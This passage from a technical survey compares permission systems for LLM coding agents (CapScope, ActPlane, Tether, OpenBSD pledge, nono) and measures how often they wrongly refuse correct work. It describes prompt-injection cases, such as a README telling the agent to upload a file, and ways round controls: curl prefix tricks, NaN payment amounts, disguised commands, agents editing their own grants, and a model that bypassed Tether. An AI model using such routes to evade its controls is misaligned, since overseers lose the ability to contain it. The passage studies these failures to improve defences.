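In the runtime that *Agentao* (2026) describes, registering a tool makes it visible and callable, but a separate permission engine rules on each call. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar separation because an agent may acquire or write new tools as it works. In Agent libOS, an action runs only if the agent has a matching capability, the task ceiling allows the action, a policy or person approves it, and enough budget remains. A person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. In CapScope, by contrast, the harness can prompt the user to approve one extra capability,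 which counts as a new Mint.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these checks depend on complete mediation. CapScope's hook must be able to stop a call before it runs, not just record it. Even then, `pytest` can take actions that the hook doesn't intercept unless a sandbox contains it. L3M has a similar gap if a human grants its broadest permission, "wild", which includes a shell with no sandbox. Eisenach and colleagues exclude that shell from their confinement argument.

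The agent must also be unable to forge or edit its authority. With the same unsandboxed shell, it could edit the file that holds its own grant, and only the review of the command could prevent this. CapScope relies on keeping its tables out of the agent's reach, AgentCap on keeping its signing keys secret, and L3M on its unproved build check.

A scope predicate can be wrong even when the harness applies it to every call. The orchestrator's `curl` permission is an example, because CapScope compares only the beginning of a command with the approved list and `curl` accepts several addresses at once. A command could start with the documentation page's address and then add the outside host and a file to upload. That command would satisfy φ, although the developer meant to allow only one page.

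Anthropic warns in its documentation that patterns restricting a command's arguments, such as those for `curl`, are fragile. It suggests blocking command-line network tools and allowing a separate web-fetching tool to reach chosen domains. A blocked program can still run under another form of its name, so Anthropic also recommends a network sandbox when the restriction must not be bypassed.

Numerical limits can fail too. Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, originally let through a payment whose amount was NaN, a value meaning "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is greater than a limit returns false, so a check that refuses only amounts above the limit accepts it. The corrected version requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the limit.

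Finally, the input to Mint must be trustworthy. CapScope's first model call receives file names, so anyone who can add a file to the repository could put instructions in its name. Bouras and colleagues did not test this attack. Even without an attack, the frozen ceiling can be too broad if the model's prediction of the task's needs is inaccurate. DelegateGuard likewise depends on its starting grant, and Tran-Truong and colleagues state that it can't repair an overbroad policy.

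## Why do a few coarse effects in the kernel keep the policy engine simple?

CapScope's hook can block a call to `pytest`, but it can't detect what the tests do once they start. The operating system's kernel can, because every program has to go through it to open a file or contact a host. If the kernel enforces only a few effect classes, such as reading, writing, executing and using the network, the policy engine has very little to compare when it allows or denies an action.

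The argument for this design has four premises: rules about effects close routes that rules about tools leave open; there are fewer kinds of effect than tools; it is easy to check that one grant lies within another; and people can test a small checker thoroughly, prove things about it and run it quickly. All four are partly true, but some support simple scopes more than coarse classes.

### Routes that tool rules miss

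Several tools can have the same effect, so a rule that names one of them leaves the others available. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *ActPlane*, which presents a policy engine that enforces rules on agents from inside the Linux kernel. They took 38 rules from real projects, such as running the tests before committing code, and had a coding agent produce 114 sequences of actions that broke them. Some broke a rule with an ordinary tool call. Others used a script the agent had written earlier, or hid the forbidden action behind a harmless-looking command.

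ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three checkers that examined only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. These checkers did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but missed nearly all of the hidden ones.

Even when the kernel enforces a rule that names a program, an agent can get around it by using a different program. For example, ActPlane can forbid an agent to run `git`, but a custom Git client would avoid that rule. The client would still have to write files and open connections, so a rule about those effects would catch it.

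### Forty tools and five classes

Suppose a harness offers 40 tools, each in exactly one of five effect classes. Switching each tool on or off separately allows 2⁴⁰ possible grants, or about 1.1 trillion, while switching whole classes on or off allows 2⁵, or 32. Adding a tool doubles the first number but doesn't change the second unless the tool has an effect outside the five classes.

These counts overstate the difference in effort, because a developer only has to set 40 switches instead of five, not choose from a list of a trillion grants. Looking up a tool's name also takes no more code than looking up its class. Classes help mainly because their settings are easier to interpret. A developer can check one switch to see whether the agent can reach the network, provided that someone has classified the tools correctly, instead of having to know what every permitted tool does.

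The disadvantage is that five switches can express only 32 of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of tools. If a task needs any other combination, the developer has to either grant excess authority or accept false denials. Classes contain eight tools on average, so granting a class to allow one tool typically permits seven others.

The number of classes can also grow, and L3M's 25 classes already allow about 34 million combinations of on/off grants. Scopes remove any practical limit on the number of possible grants, since a Write capability can be scoped to any folder on the machine. A small set of classes therefore keeps the vocabulary short, but the policy engine stays simple only if it can also compare scopes.

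### Checking that one grant lies within another

When the orchestrator delegates the edit to the patcher, the harness must check that the requested scope φ′ lies within the permitted scope φ. There are infinitely many possible paths and commands, so the harness can't check each one.

It doesn't need to if scopes have a simple form:

- For sets of effect classes, the harness checks that *E′* ⊆ *E*.
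- For sets of hosts, it checks that *H′* ⊆ *H*.
- For folders, it checks that the permitted path forms the beginning of the requested one, comparing one folder name at a time. `src/billing/fees.py` lies within `src/billing`, but `src/billing-old` does not, even though it starts with the same letters.

Bouras and colleagues store CapScope's scopes as path prefixes and lists of commands, rather than arbitrary functions, so that the harness can make such comparisons.

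If a scope can be any program that returns true or false, no procedure can always decide whether one scope lies within another. For any program *M* and whole number *n*, let φ′(*n*) be true if *M* stops within *n* steps, and let φ(*n*) always be false. A computer can evaluate either scope for a given *n*. But because φ is never true, φ′ lies within φ exactly when *M* never stops. A procedure that could compare any two scopes would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

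A policy language can be much richer than a list of folders and still allow automatic comparison, so this result rules out less than it might seem to. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) cites Cedar, a language for access rules, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, as examples. Both come with automated reasoning tools that can analyse policies, but only for one action at a time.

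The harness can also avoid the comparison by constructing the narrower scope itself. If it defines

φ′(*a*) = φ(*a*) and ψ(*a*),

then φ′ lies within φ whatever ψ is. Macaroons work this way, since their holders can only add restrictions. ActPlane applies the same idea to sub-agents, which inherit all of their parent's rules and may add more but not remove any. Undecidability is thus a reason not to accept independently written scopes in the form of arbitrary code. It isn't a reason to avoid fine scopes.

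### Testing and proving the checker

With five classes and no scopes, there are 32 possible grants and five kinds of request, so a tester can try all 160 combinations. Scopes make exhaustive testing impossible, but a proof can still cover every case, as L3M's proof does for delegation.

Tether, from a team mainly at Google DeepMind, runs each shell command in a temporary layer over the file system and records the command's system calls. It translates these calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, including reading, copying, deleting and uploading. A policy engine written in Lean, a language that supports formal proofs, then checks each action. Tether saves the changes and releases any waiting network requests only if the engine allows the actions.

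The engine also keeps a sensitivity label for each file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because copying the inventory made the report sensitive.

Sistla and colleagues proved that adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial, that rule order doesn't matter, and that a refused action leaves the security state unchanged. They also proved seven properties of one 24-rule policy, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local machine or network. An engine can therefore track files and sequences of actions and still be simple enough to verify.

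The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover the translation from system calls. The team had an AI model try to get around Tether on ten tasks, and it succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. The translator had missed hard links, for example, which give one file several names. After repairs, the success rate was zero against the third version. Much of the difficulty had moved from the policy engine to the translator.

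Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews proposed actions, caught 91.6% of the attacks and flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs. With the researchers' policy, Auto Mode flagged fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

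These figures somewhat overstate Tether's performance. They include only runs whose actions it could trace and model, and the team had refined the policy using traces from the benchmarks. Tether might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

### pledge, unveil and SELinux

Operating-system developers faced the same choice between coarse and fine rules long before LLM agents, and OpenBSD, a Unix-like system known for its focus on security, chose coarse ones. A program calls `pledge` to tell the kernel which kinds of operation it will need. The *pledge* manual page lists 33 keywords for these, including `rpath` for opening files to read and `inet` for internet connections. One keyword, `stdio`, covers about 70 system calls. The kernel kills a process that attempts an operation it did not declare, and a process can give up permissions but never regain them. OpenBSD's developers chose what each keyword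 covers by studying what many programs do.

A program can also set the promises that will apply to the next program it starts. A harness on OpenBSD could use this to start `pytest` without `inet`, so that planted code in `fees.py` could not open an internet connection. If the harness did not set them, `pytest` would start with no pledge restrictions.

The promises specify almost nothing about which files a program may use. An older OpenBSD manual page, *pledge(2)*, shows a version of the call that also took a list of paths. OpenBSD now handles paths through a separate call, `unveil`, which takes a path and a few permission letters. For example, `"rw"` makes a path available for reading and writing in the Rust interface documented in Docs.rs' *openbsd*. OpenBSD thus separates the effect class from its scope, much as CapScope's capabilities do.

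Linux offers finer control through seccomp, which lets developers write their own filters for system calls. Alhindi (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, asked seven developers with seccomp experience to sandbox a program, and concluded that seccomp is too powerful to be easy to use correctly. *Threadbox* (2025), which proposes a simpler mechanism, reports that some of these participants allowed more system calls than their program needed. It also reports that developers sometimes use seccomp to imitate `pledge`. The sample is small, but it suggests that finer controls can lead to broader permissions when developers struggle to write the rules.

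SELinux, another Linux mechanism, is finer-grained still. It labels every process and file, and a central policy specifies what processes with one label may do to objects with another. Sistla and colleagues mention in passing that the security community took about five years to develop practical SELinux policies, but this is not a measured comparison with OpenBSD.

The two systems also differ in who writes the rules. A program's own developers add its `pledge` calls and know what it does, whereas SELinux policy authors often write rules for other people's programs. A harness author is in a similar position, because nobody knows in advance exactly which commands an agent will run. The success of `pledge` is therefore only weak evidence that coarse classes will suit agents equally well.

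Coarse promises still leave some complexity. OpenBSD has separate keywords for tape drives, video devices and the firewall, and it separates looking up a domain name from other network use. The kernel also applies special restrictions to individual system calls. OpenBSD's developers wrote these complicated rules once, so other programmers need only a few keywords.

### Landlock, Seatbelt and eBPF

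A harness on Linux or macOS can get similar protection from nono, an open-source sandbox for agents. Help Net Security's *Nono* explains that the sandbox uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, two kernel features that permanently remove privileges from a process. The harness lists what the process may read, write and execute, then applies the sandbox. Docs.rs' *nono 0.74.0* notes that the library has no function for expanding those permissions afterwards.

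For the fee repair, the harness could let the agent read the repository, write to `fees.py` and execute Python. Python also has to load files from elsewhere on the machine. An example in Docs.rs' *nono 0.1.0* warns developers to add every path, including system paths such as `/usr`. So a short description of the task can become a much longer list of paths by the time it reaches the kernel.

Limits that last for the whole life of a process are awkward if one step needs the network and another should not have it. A newer nono feature gives each tool call its own permissions, which expire when the call ends, so the tests and the documentation lookup could have different network access. The tools also receive placeholder credentials, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real ones only in requests to approved services. A planted script that copied a placeholder would not have the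 real key.

ActPlane uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel when a process performs certain operations, such as opening a file or making a connection. ActPlane's kernel code is about 1,800 lines long. Zheng and colleagues measured how long common operations took with different numbers of rules loaded. None of the rules matched, so the figures exclude the time needed to block an operation.

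| Operation | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a process | 48.94 µs | 52.06 µs | 74.05 µs | 69.33 µs |
| Execute a program | 248.30 µs | 263.95 µs | 314.86 µs | 317.03 µs |
| Open a file | 0.58 µs | 1.24 µs | 6.92 µs | 13.40 µs |
| Write to a file | 0.27 µs | 0.78 µs | 0.79 µs | 0.84 µs |
| Open a connection | 0.58 µs | 0.61 µs | 1.98 µs | 3.17 µs |

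Opening a file took 23 times as long with 100 rules, but the difference was about 13 millionths of a second. With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent session and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel, which creates many processes and files. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. A model response takes between 2 and 10 seconds, so few users would notice these delays.

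Speed is therefore a good reason to use a deterministic checker instead of a second model, but not to stop at five classes. The method of observing effects can affect speed more than the number of rules does. Tether uses `strace`, which records system calls, and Sistla and colleagues report that this slowed their experiments significantly. They suggest eBPF as a faster replacement.

### What the operating system can't see

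The main objection to this design is that the kernel can detect effects but not their meaning. It can detect that a process has written to a file or connected to a server, but not why, who will receive a message sent through that server, or whether the agent was supposed to do something else first. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentKernel* that a planted instruction in a tool's response is valid data and breaks no system-call rule. The kernel also can't detect whether the text being written is based on a corrupted memory.

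At PocketOS, managing domain names and deleting a volume both involved requests to Railway, so a rule that limited the agent to Railway's servers would have allowed the deletion. A kernel can also count incidental access as use. A recursive `grep` may open secret files while searching for something else, and this accounted for 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files in 64 popular repositories to find out what developers want from agents. They found 1,361 rules about how an agent should behave and sorted them by what a program would have to examine to enforce them.

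| What a check would examine | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style of communication | 17% | Explain changes before making them |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` in JavaScript |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events and how they relate | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

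Only the last two groups, about 45% of the rules, are suitable for enforcement by the operating system. Many of these still lack the detail a program would need to apply them directly. Among the 1,127 rules outside the first group, 26.4% specified everything a checker would need. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the tests. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update to a dependency.

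The need for task context is thus fairly uncommon in this sample. Facts about a project usually stay the same from one request to the next, so a harness could look them up once and reuse them. Rules about several events are harder, since 95% of them required some context and 19% required knowledge of the task.

The study is only indirect evidence about permissions. Instruction files contain a lot of coding advice, such as preferring `const`, that a permission system doesn't need to enforce. The sample also favoured AI-agent projects, and models did most of the labelling, with people checking 100 statements. The study shows that coarse effects can't express most of what developers ask of agents, but not how often a coarse permission would block correct work or allow harm.

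### Dividing the rules between layers

Supporters of coarse effects can accept this objection and keep the design. The operating system can enforce the classes, each grant can carry its own scope, and the harness can handle rules that depend on meaning. In the billing example, the kernel would deny `pytest` network access, and the grant would list `fees.py` and the documentation site. The harness could require a successful test run before the agent reports that it has finished, but the developer would still have to judge whether the new fee is correct. Zou and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a layer above system-call enforcement tracks identity, memory and intent.

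This works well only if the layers exchange information. When Zheng and colleagues removed ActPlane's explanations for its refusals, the kernel checks still detected 75% of the violations, but the agent then complied in only 31% of those cases, compared with 98% when it received explanations. However, the version with explanations also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 compliant sequences, compared with one for the version without them.

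ActPlane also shows that the kernel can enforce rules involving several events. An agent can read the repository, work out which command runs the tests and write a rule that blocks a commit until those tests have passed. An agent produced rules that compiled for all 607 suitable instructions, for an average of 2.8 cents each. Zheng and colleagues treat these rules as protection against mistakes, because an attacker who controls the agent could make it write weak ones. For protection against attackers, they rely on rules loaded before the agent starts, which the agent can't remove.

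Designs that check tools and their arguments are better at handling effects on someone else's computer. When an agent pays an invoice or deletes a cloud volume, the local kernel can detect little more than an encrypted connection. In a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. Some of those it missed were uploads or database changes inside another service. Tether can read unencrypted web requests, but it can decrypt secure ones only for the simulated services in its experiments.

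Agent libOS puts its checks in the core of the agent runtime, at the code that performs each operation. Zhang defines separate resources for Git operations, remote methods and MCP items, so the runtime can distinguish two requests that go to the same server. *PACE* (2026) describes each call by its effects, using a schema for the tool, but it also derives a capability from the user's authenticated request and limits that capability's purpose, resource, arguments, budget, expiry and delegation depth. Its policy engine therefore has more to check than one with five effect classes.

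These designs still need a sandbox around programs such as `pytest`, and Zhang does not claim that Agent libOS provides kernel-grade isolation. Which layer matters more depends on where the important effects occur. Nearly all of the fee repair takes place on the developer's machine, where the kernel can observe it, and limiting the web tool to one host covers most of the rest. An agent that pays invoices might make all its payments through one approved server, so its tools would have to enforce the limits on amounts and recipients.

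## How do permission systems come to refuse correct work?

If the developer denies the agent all network access, the instruction in the README can't make it send a file out, but the agent also can't look up the documentation page. Refusing the lookup is a false denial, which means refusing an action that a correct and authorised way of doing the user's task requires.

"Correct" excludes actions that the agent proposes by mistake, and "authorised" excludes helpful actions that the developer wouldn't allow, such as running the tests with a production password. Someone has to judge what is authorised separately from the policy that produced the refusal, because if the policy decides what is authorised, no refusal can be false.

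### Refusals and other failures

The fee repair can run into trouble in several ways, and only one of them is a false denial.

| Event | Type |
|---|---|
| The harness blocks a request to the README's host | Justified refusal |
| The harness blocks a request for the documentation page | False denial |
| The agent changes the tax calculation instead of the fee | Planning failure |
| The harness offers no tool that can run `pytest` | Missing tool |

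*AgentGuardian* (2026), which presents a system that learns access policies for agents, similarly separates wrongful blocks from the model's own failures. Its false rejection rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly blocks. A separate rate covers harmless cases that broke no rule but failed because the model reasoned inconsistently.

False denials can be counted per action or per task. The rate per action is the share of authorised, correct actions that the harness refuses. The rate per task is the share of authorised tasks that fail because of such refusals. The two rates can differ widely. For example, if the harness refuses an agent's request for the documentation page five times, but the agent then works out the right fee from comments in the code, there are five false denials and no failed task.

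### From calls to tasks

Suppose the harness wrongly refuses each call with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one refusal is enough to end the task. A task with *n* calls then fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Longer tasks do much worse:

| False denials per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
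| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

Both assumptions are unrealistic. An agent can often find another way to do the work. If it recovers from each refusal with probability *r*, *p*(1 − *r*) replaces *p* in the formula. With *r* = 50%, the failure rate for 20 calls falls from 18% to 9.5%.

Refusals also tend to occur together, because one missing permission blocks every call that needs it. If a harness wrongly refuses 200 calls across 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, its false refusal rate is 1% per call. About 182 tasks fail if the refusals are independent and any refusal fails its task, but only ten fail if the refusals cover every call in ten tasks.

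In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy allowed connections to 205 listed domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator privileges.

Before interpreting the results, the researchers checked which tasks were still possible under the policy. The benchmark's own solution worked unchanged on 50 tasks. For another 32, they had to write a different solution that complied with the policy. The remaining seven had no compliant solution, so no agent could have recovered.

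On the 82 solvable tasks, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the loss came from the 32 tasks whose usual solution the policy blocked. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, the change was too small to distinguish from noise.

The refusals were far from independent. Only about a third of the runs under the strict policy had any, but runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5, largely because the agents kept trying. Five tasks accounted for half of all refusals. The formula for independent calls would therefore give a poor estimate of how many tasks fail.

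The share of runs in which agents gave up early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts, and 37% were wrong solutions. Successful runs also used 26% more tokens than matching runs without restrictions. On one task, building a compiler, an agent's median cost nearly tripled while its success rate stayed at 84%, so the task's failure rate would not show the added cost.

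A benchmark can count successful runs as failures. In one task, agents built a database tool in a folder the policy let them write to, but the benchmark's test looked for it only in the usual system folder. The test therefore scored every run under the strict policy as a failure. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected the test, the success rate was 80.6%.

Their agents received no explanation of the policy and saw its refusals only as ordinary errors. Explanations might have helped. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a test of three responses to a blocked call, on 70 cases that each included an attack. In runs with a refusal, the agent still finished the user's task 50% of the time when it was told which condition had failed, compared with 32.5% when it got a generic message and 34.9% when it got no message. The last two figures appear to rest on only about 40 runs each. Since the cases contained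 attacks, many of the refusals were presumably justified, so 50% is not an estimate of *r* for false denials. The results do suggest that recovery depends partly on what the harness tells the agent.

### Wanted and unwanted effects in one class

The network ban in the fee repair is the simplest cause of a false denial, because a single class covers both the documentation lookup and the upload that the README requests. A list of permitted hosts solves the problem here, but the problem can return when one host handles both safe and unsafe requests. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a social media site where an agent with sensitive data might safely read a post but not publish one (*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*). Their prototype limits network access by domain, so it has to treat both requests alike, and they acknowledge that this produces false positives. Similarly,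 if the documentation site accepted public comments, an agent could post a stolen file there, and a developer worried about that would have to block the whole site.

A tool can combine effects in the same way. Adam and colleagues consider a tool called `write_file`, which is described only as writing text to a file but also reports the text's size to a metrics service. If an agent used it to edit `fees.py` in a session with no network access, a harness that accepts or rejects whole tools would have to refuse the edit, even though the developer wants it and doesn't care about the metrics. The researchers added the reporting code themselves to imitate a recent leak in the agent software OpenClaw.

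### Assuming the worst about a tool

A harness that can't determine how dangerous an action is may put it in a stricter class than it needs. This is usually the safer mistake, since the opposite one could release a private file. But harmless actions then require permissions the agent doesn't have. In the earlier division of the fee repair, the patcher may read everything in `src/billing/` but may not run commands. CapScope treats all shell commands as Exec, so it would refuse `grep late_fee src/billing/fees.py`, even though the command only reads a file the patcher may read. In this case, the patcher can easily recover by opening the file with its reading tool.

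Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can lead to more serious refusals. It can find every effect a tool might have, including effects that the description omits, but it must consider every possible execution. `write_file` receives its path only when it is called, so the analysis has to assume that the tool could write anywhere. If the developer permits writes only within the repository, the harness must reject the tool altogether, which also blocks the call that would edit `fees.py`.

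Adam and colleagues address this by adding a small sandbox around each effect inside the tool. The agent's software sends a policy with every call, and the sandbox checks the actual path against that policy just before writing. The static analysis then only has to verify that every effect passes through a sandbox and that the tool's code can't alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

They compared this hybrid with other protections in three scenarios. Each had one version in which the agent did only what the user intended and another in which something unwanted happened.

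| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox and the static analysis both refused correct work in the same scenario. The user had asked the agent to save a key in the project folder and add some lines to `.bashrc`, a file that runs whenever a shell starts. The fixed sandbox blocks all changes to such files because those changes are usually suspicious. The static analysis refused because it couldn't determine where the writes would go.

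Three scenarios are too few to estimate a false-denial rate. What the researchers call an "oracle" gave the prototype a suitable policy for each request, so the comparison doesn't test whether a real system would have inferred that the user wanted `.bashrc` changed. The hybrid also requires tool developers to modify their code. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals in Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably.

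### Two layers with different writable folders

Some tests create scratch files in the system's temporary folder. Suppose the policy engine allows `pytest` to write there, but the operating-system sandbox allows writes only in the repository. The policy engine approves the command, but the sandbox blocks the write and the tests fail with a permission error. The policy engine's log shows no refusal, and the agent may conclude that its correction to the fee was wrong.

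*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested several versions of a system that divides work between a planner that proposes actions, a policy gate that rules on them, an executor that carries them out and an auditor that reviews the records. Of the 313 test cases, 54 were ordinary tasks that the agent should be able to do. The gate refused none of these 54, but after Jing added the operating-system sandbox, the system refused 11 (20.4%).

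These results came from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing reviewed the 11 refusals and found that five involved operations that only read data, which the simulation had treated as writes. Jing says the real sandbox doesn't refuse them. Correcting the error raised completed tasks from 43 to 48 out of 54, or 88.9%. The other six refusals gave a corrected false-denial rate of 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 22.2%.

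Jing traces the remaining refusals to a mismatch between the folders that the gate and the sandbox allow. The gate's list of permitted places includes the workspace and the temporary area, but the sandbox permits writes only in the session's working directory.

The six denials may not all have been false. Jing's account calls them "genuine constraints", because the target was outside the writable folder or the operation would have written into a protected area, yet it includes them in the false-denial rate. The benchmark had classified all 54 tasks as legitimate work before testing began, which supports including them. But if someone protected an area deliberately, the sandbox is supposed to refuse writes there, and the benchmark's label may be wrong. A refused write to the protected area is easier to justify than one to the temporary area, which looks like a false denial because the system's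 own gate had approved the write. The true rate could therefore be lower than 11.1%.

The simulation adds further uncertainty. Jing ran 94 attack commands against the real sandbox but did not run the ordinary tasks there. The simulation agreed with the real sandbox on 89.4% of these commands, mostly ones that had no effect in either. It predicted that five commands would take effect, but five different ones did. The figure of 48 out of 54 is therefore a corrected estimate rather than a count of tasks completed on the real system.

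The gate's record of no false denials also depends on how approval requests are counted. The gate can ask a person to approve an action, and in Jing's main results, such a request counts as if the action had run. In actual use, the system treats an unanswered request as a refusal, so an agent working overnight might get less done than these results suggest.

In the same simulation, the sandbox reduced the success rate of attacks designed to get around the gate from 30.8% to 7.7%, so removing it to recover the six tasks would let more of those attacks succeed. Jing recommends making the two lists of writable places match, which could recover the legitimate tasks while keeping the sandbox.

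Jing also found refusals caused by a bug rather than by the policy. An undefined variable made two kinds of request fail every time, and the software treated the error as a refusal. Refusing on error is a sensible default, but here it made a broken feature look like strict security. The overall results didn't reveal the bug, and Jing found it only through tests that carried out the actions.

### Needs that appear during the task

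The grant for the fee repair allows the agent to edit only `src/billing/fees.py`. Suppose the agent finds that this file takes the fee from `src/billing/rates.json`, where somebody entered the wrong number. The right fix is to change that number, but the harness refuses the edit because nobody knew about the second file when setting the scope.

The agent might then write the correct fee directly into `fees.py`. The tests would pass, and the harness would record one refusal followed by a successful task. But the library would no longer use its table of rates, so later updates to the table would have no effect. A false denial can lower the quality of the work without causing a visible failure.

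Gaps are hard to avoid when someone sets permissions in advance. Bouras and colleagues' CapScope omitted two write permissions in its evaluation, and PORTICO, another permission system, starts with narrow permissions by design.

A long general list doesn't guarantee coverage either. Davidovich and colleagues adapted their 205 permitted domains from the default list for Claude Code's web version. The benchmark's own solutions used 30 domains, and only nine of them were on the list. The researchers left the other 21 blocked to avoid tailoring the policy to the tasks. Network limits alone still made only one task impossible, because in every other case an agent could get an equivalent from a permitted site, for example by installing packages for the R programming language from a different archive.

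### Work lost without a refusal

An agent with no shell may be unable to run `pytest`, though the harness may never refuse a call. L3M, for example, omits the shell tool instead of refusing calls to it, so the false-denial rate per action could be zero even if no task succeeded. To detect this loss, researchers have to compare how many tasks the agent completes with and without the tool.

Eisenach and colleagues made that comparison on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks. Without a shell, L3M's pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, fell from 41.7% to 27.0%, and its successful attempts fell from 34 to 18. Their estimate that tame tools deliver about two thirds of what the shell does therefore depends on the measure: the ratio is 65% for pass@3 but 53% for successful attempts. The ratios differ because L3M solved tasks less consistently without a shell, and pass@3 gives a task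 the same credit whether the agent solves it once or three times. Pass@3 suits a developer who can run the agent several times and pick the best result, but the number of successful attempts is more informative for someone who will run it once.

The selection of tasks may also have made the loss larger than it would be on a broader set. Eisenach and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Code had finished in a median time of at most an hour in a public run, and tasks that an agent with a shell can finish quickly might suit the shell particularly well.

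Some of the loss occurs because agents have too few permitted substitutes for restricted tools. L3M lets an agent write small programs from permitted operations and use them as new tools. Pass@3 for tame tools was 27.0% with this feature and 24.3% without it, a difference of about one task. In separate runs in which a second model reviewed each shell call, the agent switched to a tame tool in about 6% of the reviewed calls. So a safer equivalent sometimes existed, but the reviewers and agents seldom chose one.

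### A reported rate of zero

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, reports a false-denial rate of 0.00 for a protocol that takes an agent's history into account. The protocol gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. By default, it approves requests that score up to 39, refuses those that score 70 or more and refers the rest to a person. Repeated requests and recent refusals raise the score, and after several refusals in a row, the protocol refuses everything from that agent for a period.

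A permission system can also wrongly refuse a request because of the agent's earlier requests. An earlier version of the protocol counted all of an agent's requests together, so frequent harmless actions could lead it to refuse an unrelated one. In the fee repair, running the tests many times might have led it to refuse the agent's documentation lookup. Fernandez demonstrated the fault in an experiment and corrected it by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource.

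The figure of 0.00 comes from 20 requests, which Fernandez scored under five sets of thresholds. A request counted as a false denial if the protocol approved it under the default thresholds but refused it under another set. Because the test treats the default decisions as correct, it can't detect mistakes in them. Requests approved by default score 39 or less, so a stricter set could refuse one only by lowering the refusal threshold from 70 to 39 or below.

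Stricter thresholds moved requests from approval to referral, which the test doesn't count as denial. Referral is useful because a person can still approve the request, but if nobody is available, the agent has to stop or find another way to continue.

The sample of 20 requests is also small. Even if all of them had been legitimate by an independent standard, zero false denials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Applying five sets of thresholds to the same requests doesn't change that.

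Fernandez also examined the period after a simulated attack, when three earlier refusals had added 15 points to the agent's scores. A weather query scored 15 and a user-profile lookup scored 30, so the protocol still approved both. A system audit's score rose from 60 to 75, which changed the result from referral to refusal. Fernandez doesn't count this as a false denial, because the audit is a privileged action and the protocol is meant to be stricter after an attack. The policy is reasonable, but an administrator who needed the audit to investigate the attack would still lose access to it, and the extra points last for 24 hours.

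In another experiment in the same paper, an agent made ten identical payment requests, each acceptable by itself. The protocol approved two, referred one to a person and refused seven. Those refusals were justified if an attacker had taken over the agent, but they were false denials if the user had asked for all ten payments. The requests look the same in both cases, so a test can distinguish the cases only if someone records beforehand which payments the user authorised.

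## What do finer scopes recover, and what do they prevent?

A finer network permission can allow the documentation lookup and block the upload to the README's host if the harness can check some difference between them. The two calls may differ in which resource they affect, where their arguments came from, or which agent makes them.

### Splitting the network and write permissions

Each of the example's two broad permissions can be narrowed in these three ways. Banning the whole effect class would block every correct call in the table, while granting the whole class would allow every harmful one.

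| Permission | Split by | Narrower form | Correct call it allows | Harmful call it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Resource | The documentation site | The documentation lookup | An upload to the README's host |
| Network | Argument's origin | Addresses in the developer's request | A lookup on any page the developer mentions | A request to an address from the README |
| Network | Agent | The orchestrator only | The orchestrator's lookup | An upload by the runner after it reads planted test output |
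| Write | Resource | `src/billing/fees.py` | The fee correction | A change to a startup file |
| Write | Argument's origin | Paths in the developer's request, with text from any source | A correction based on the documentation page | An edit to a file that only the README names |
| Write | Agent | The patcher only | The patcher's correction | An edit by the runner after it reads planted test output |

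Splitting permissions by resource works only if someone knows the right host or file in advance. Origin rules don't need a list of hosts or files, but they need a more specific request than the one in the example. The developer asked the agent to fix the fee but didn't name a file. The agent found `fees.py` by reading the repository, so a strict origin rule would refuse the correct edit.

Splitting by agent gives little protection by itself if the agent with the permission also reads the planted text. The orchestrator reads the README, so limiting network access to the orchestrator wouldn't prevent the upload. The splits work better together. For example, the harness could let only the orchestrator use the network, and only to reach the documentation site.

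### The origin of each argument

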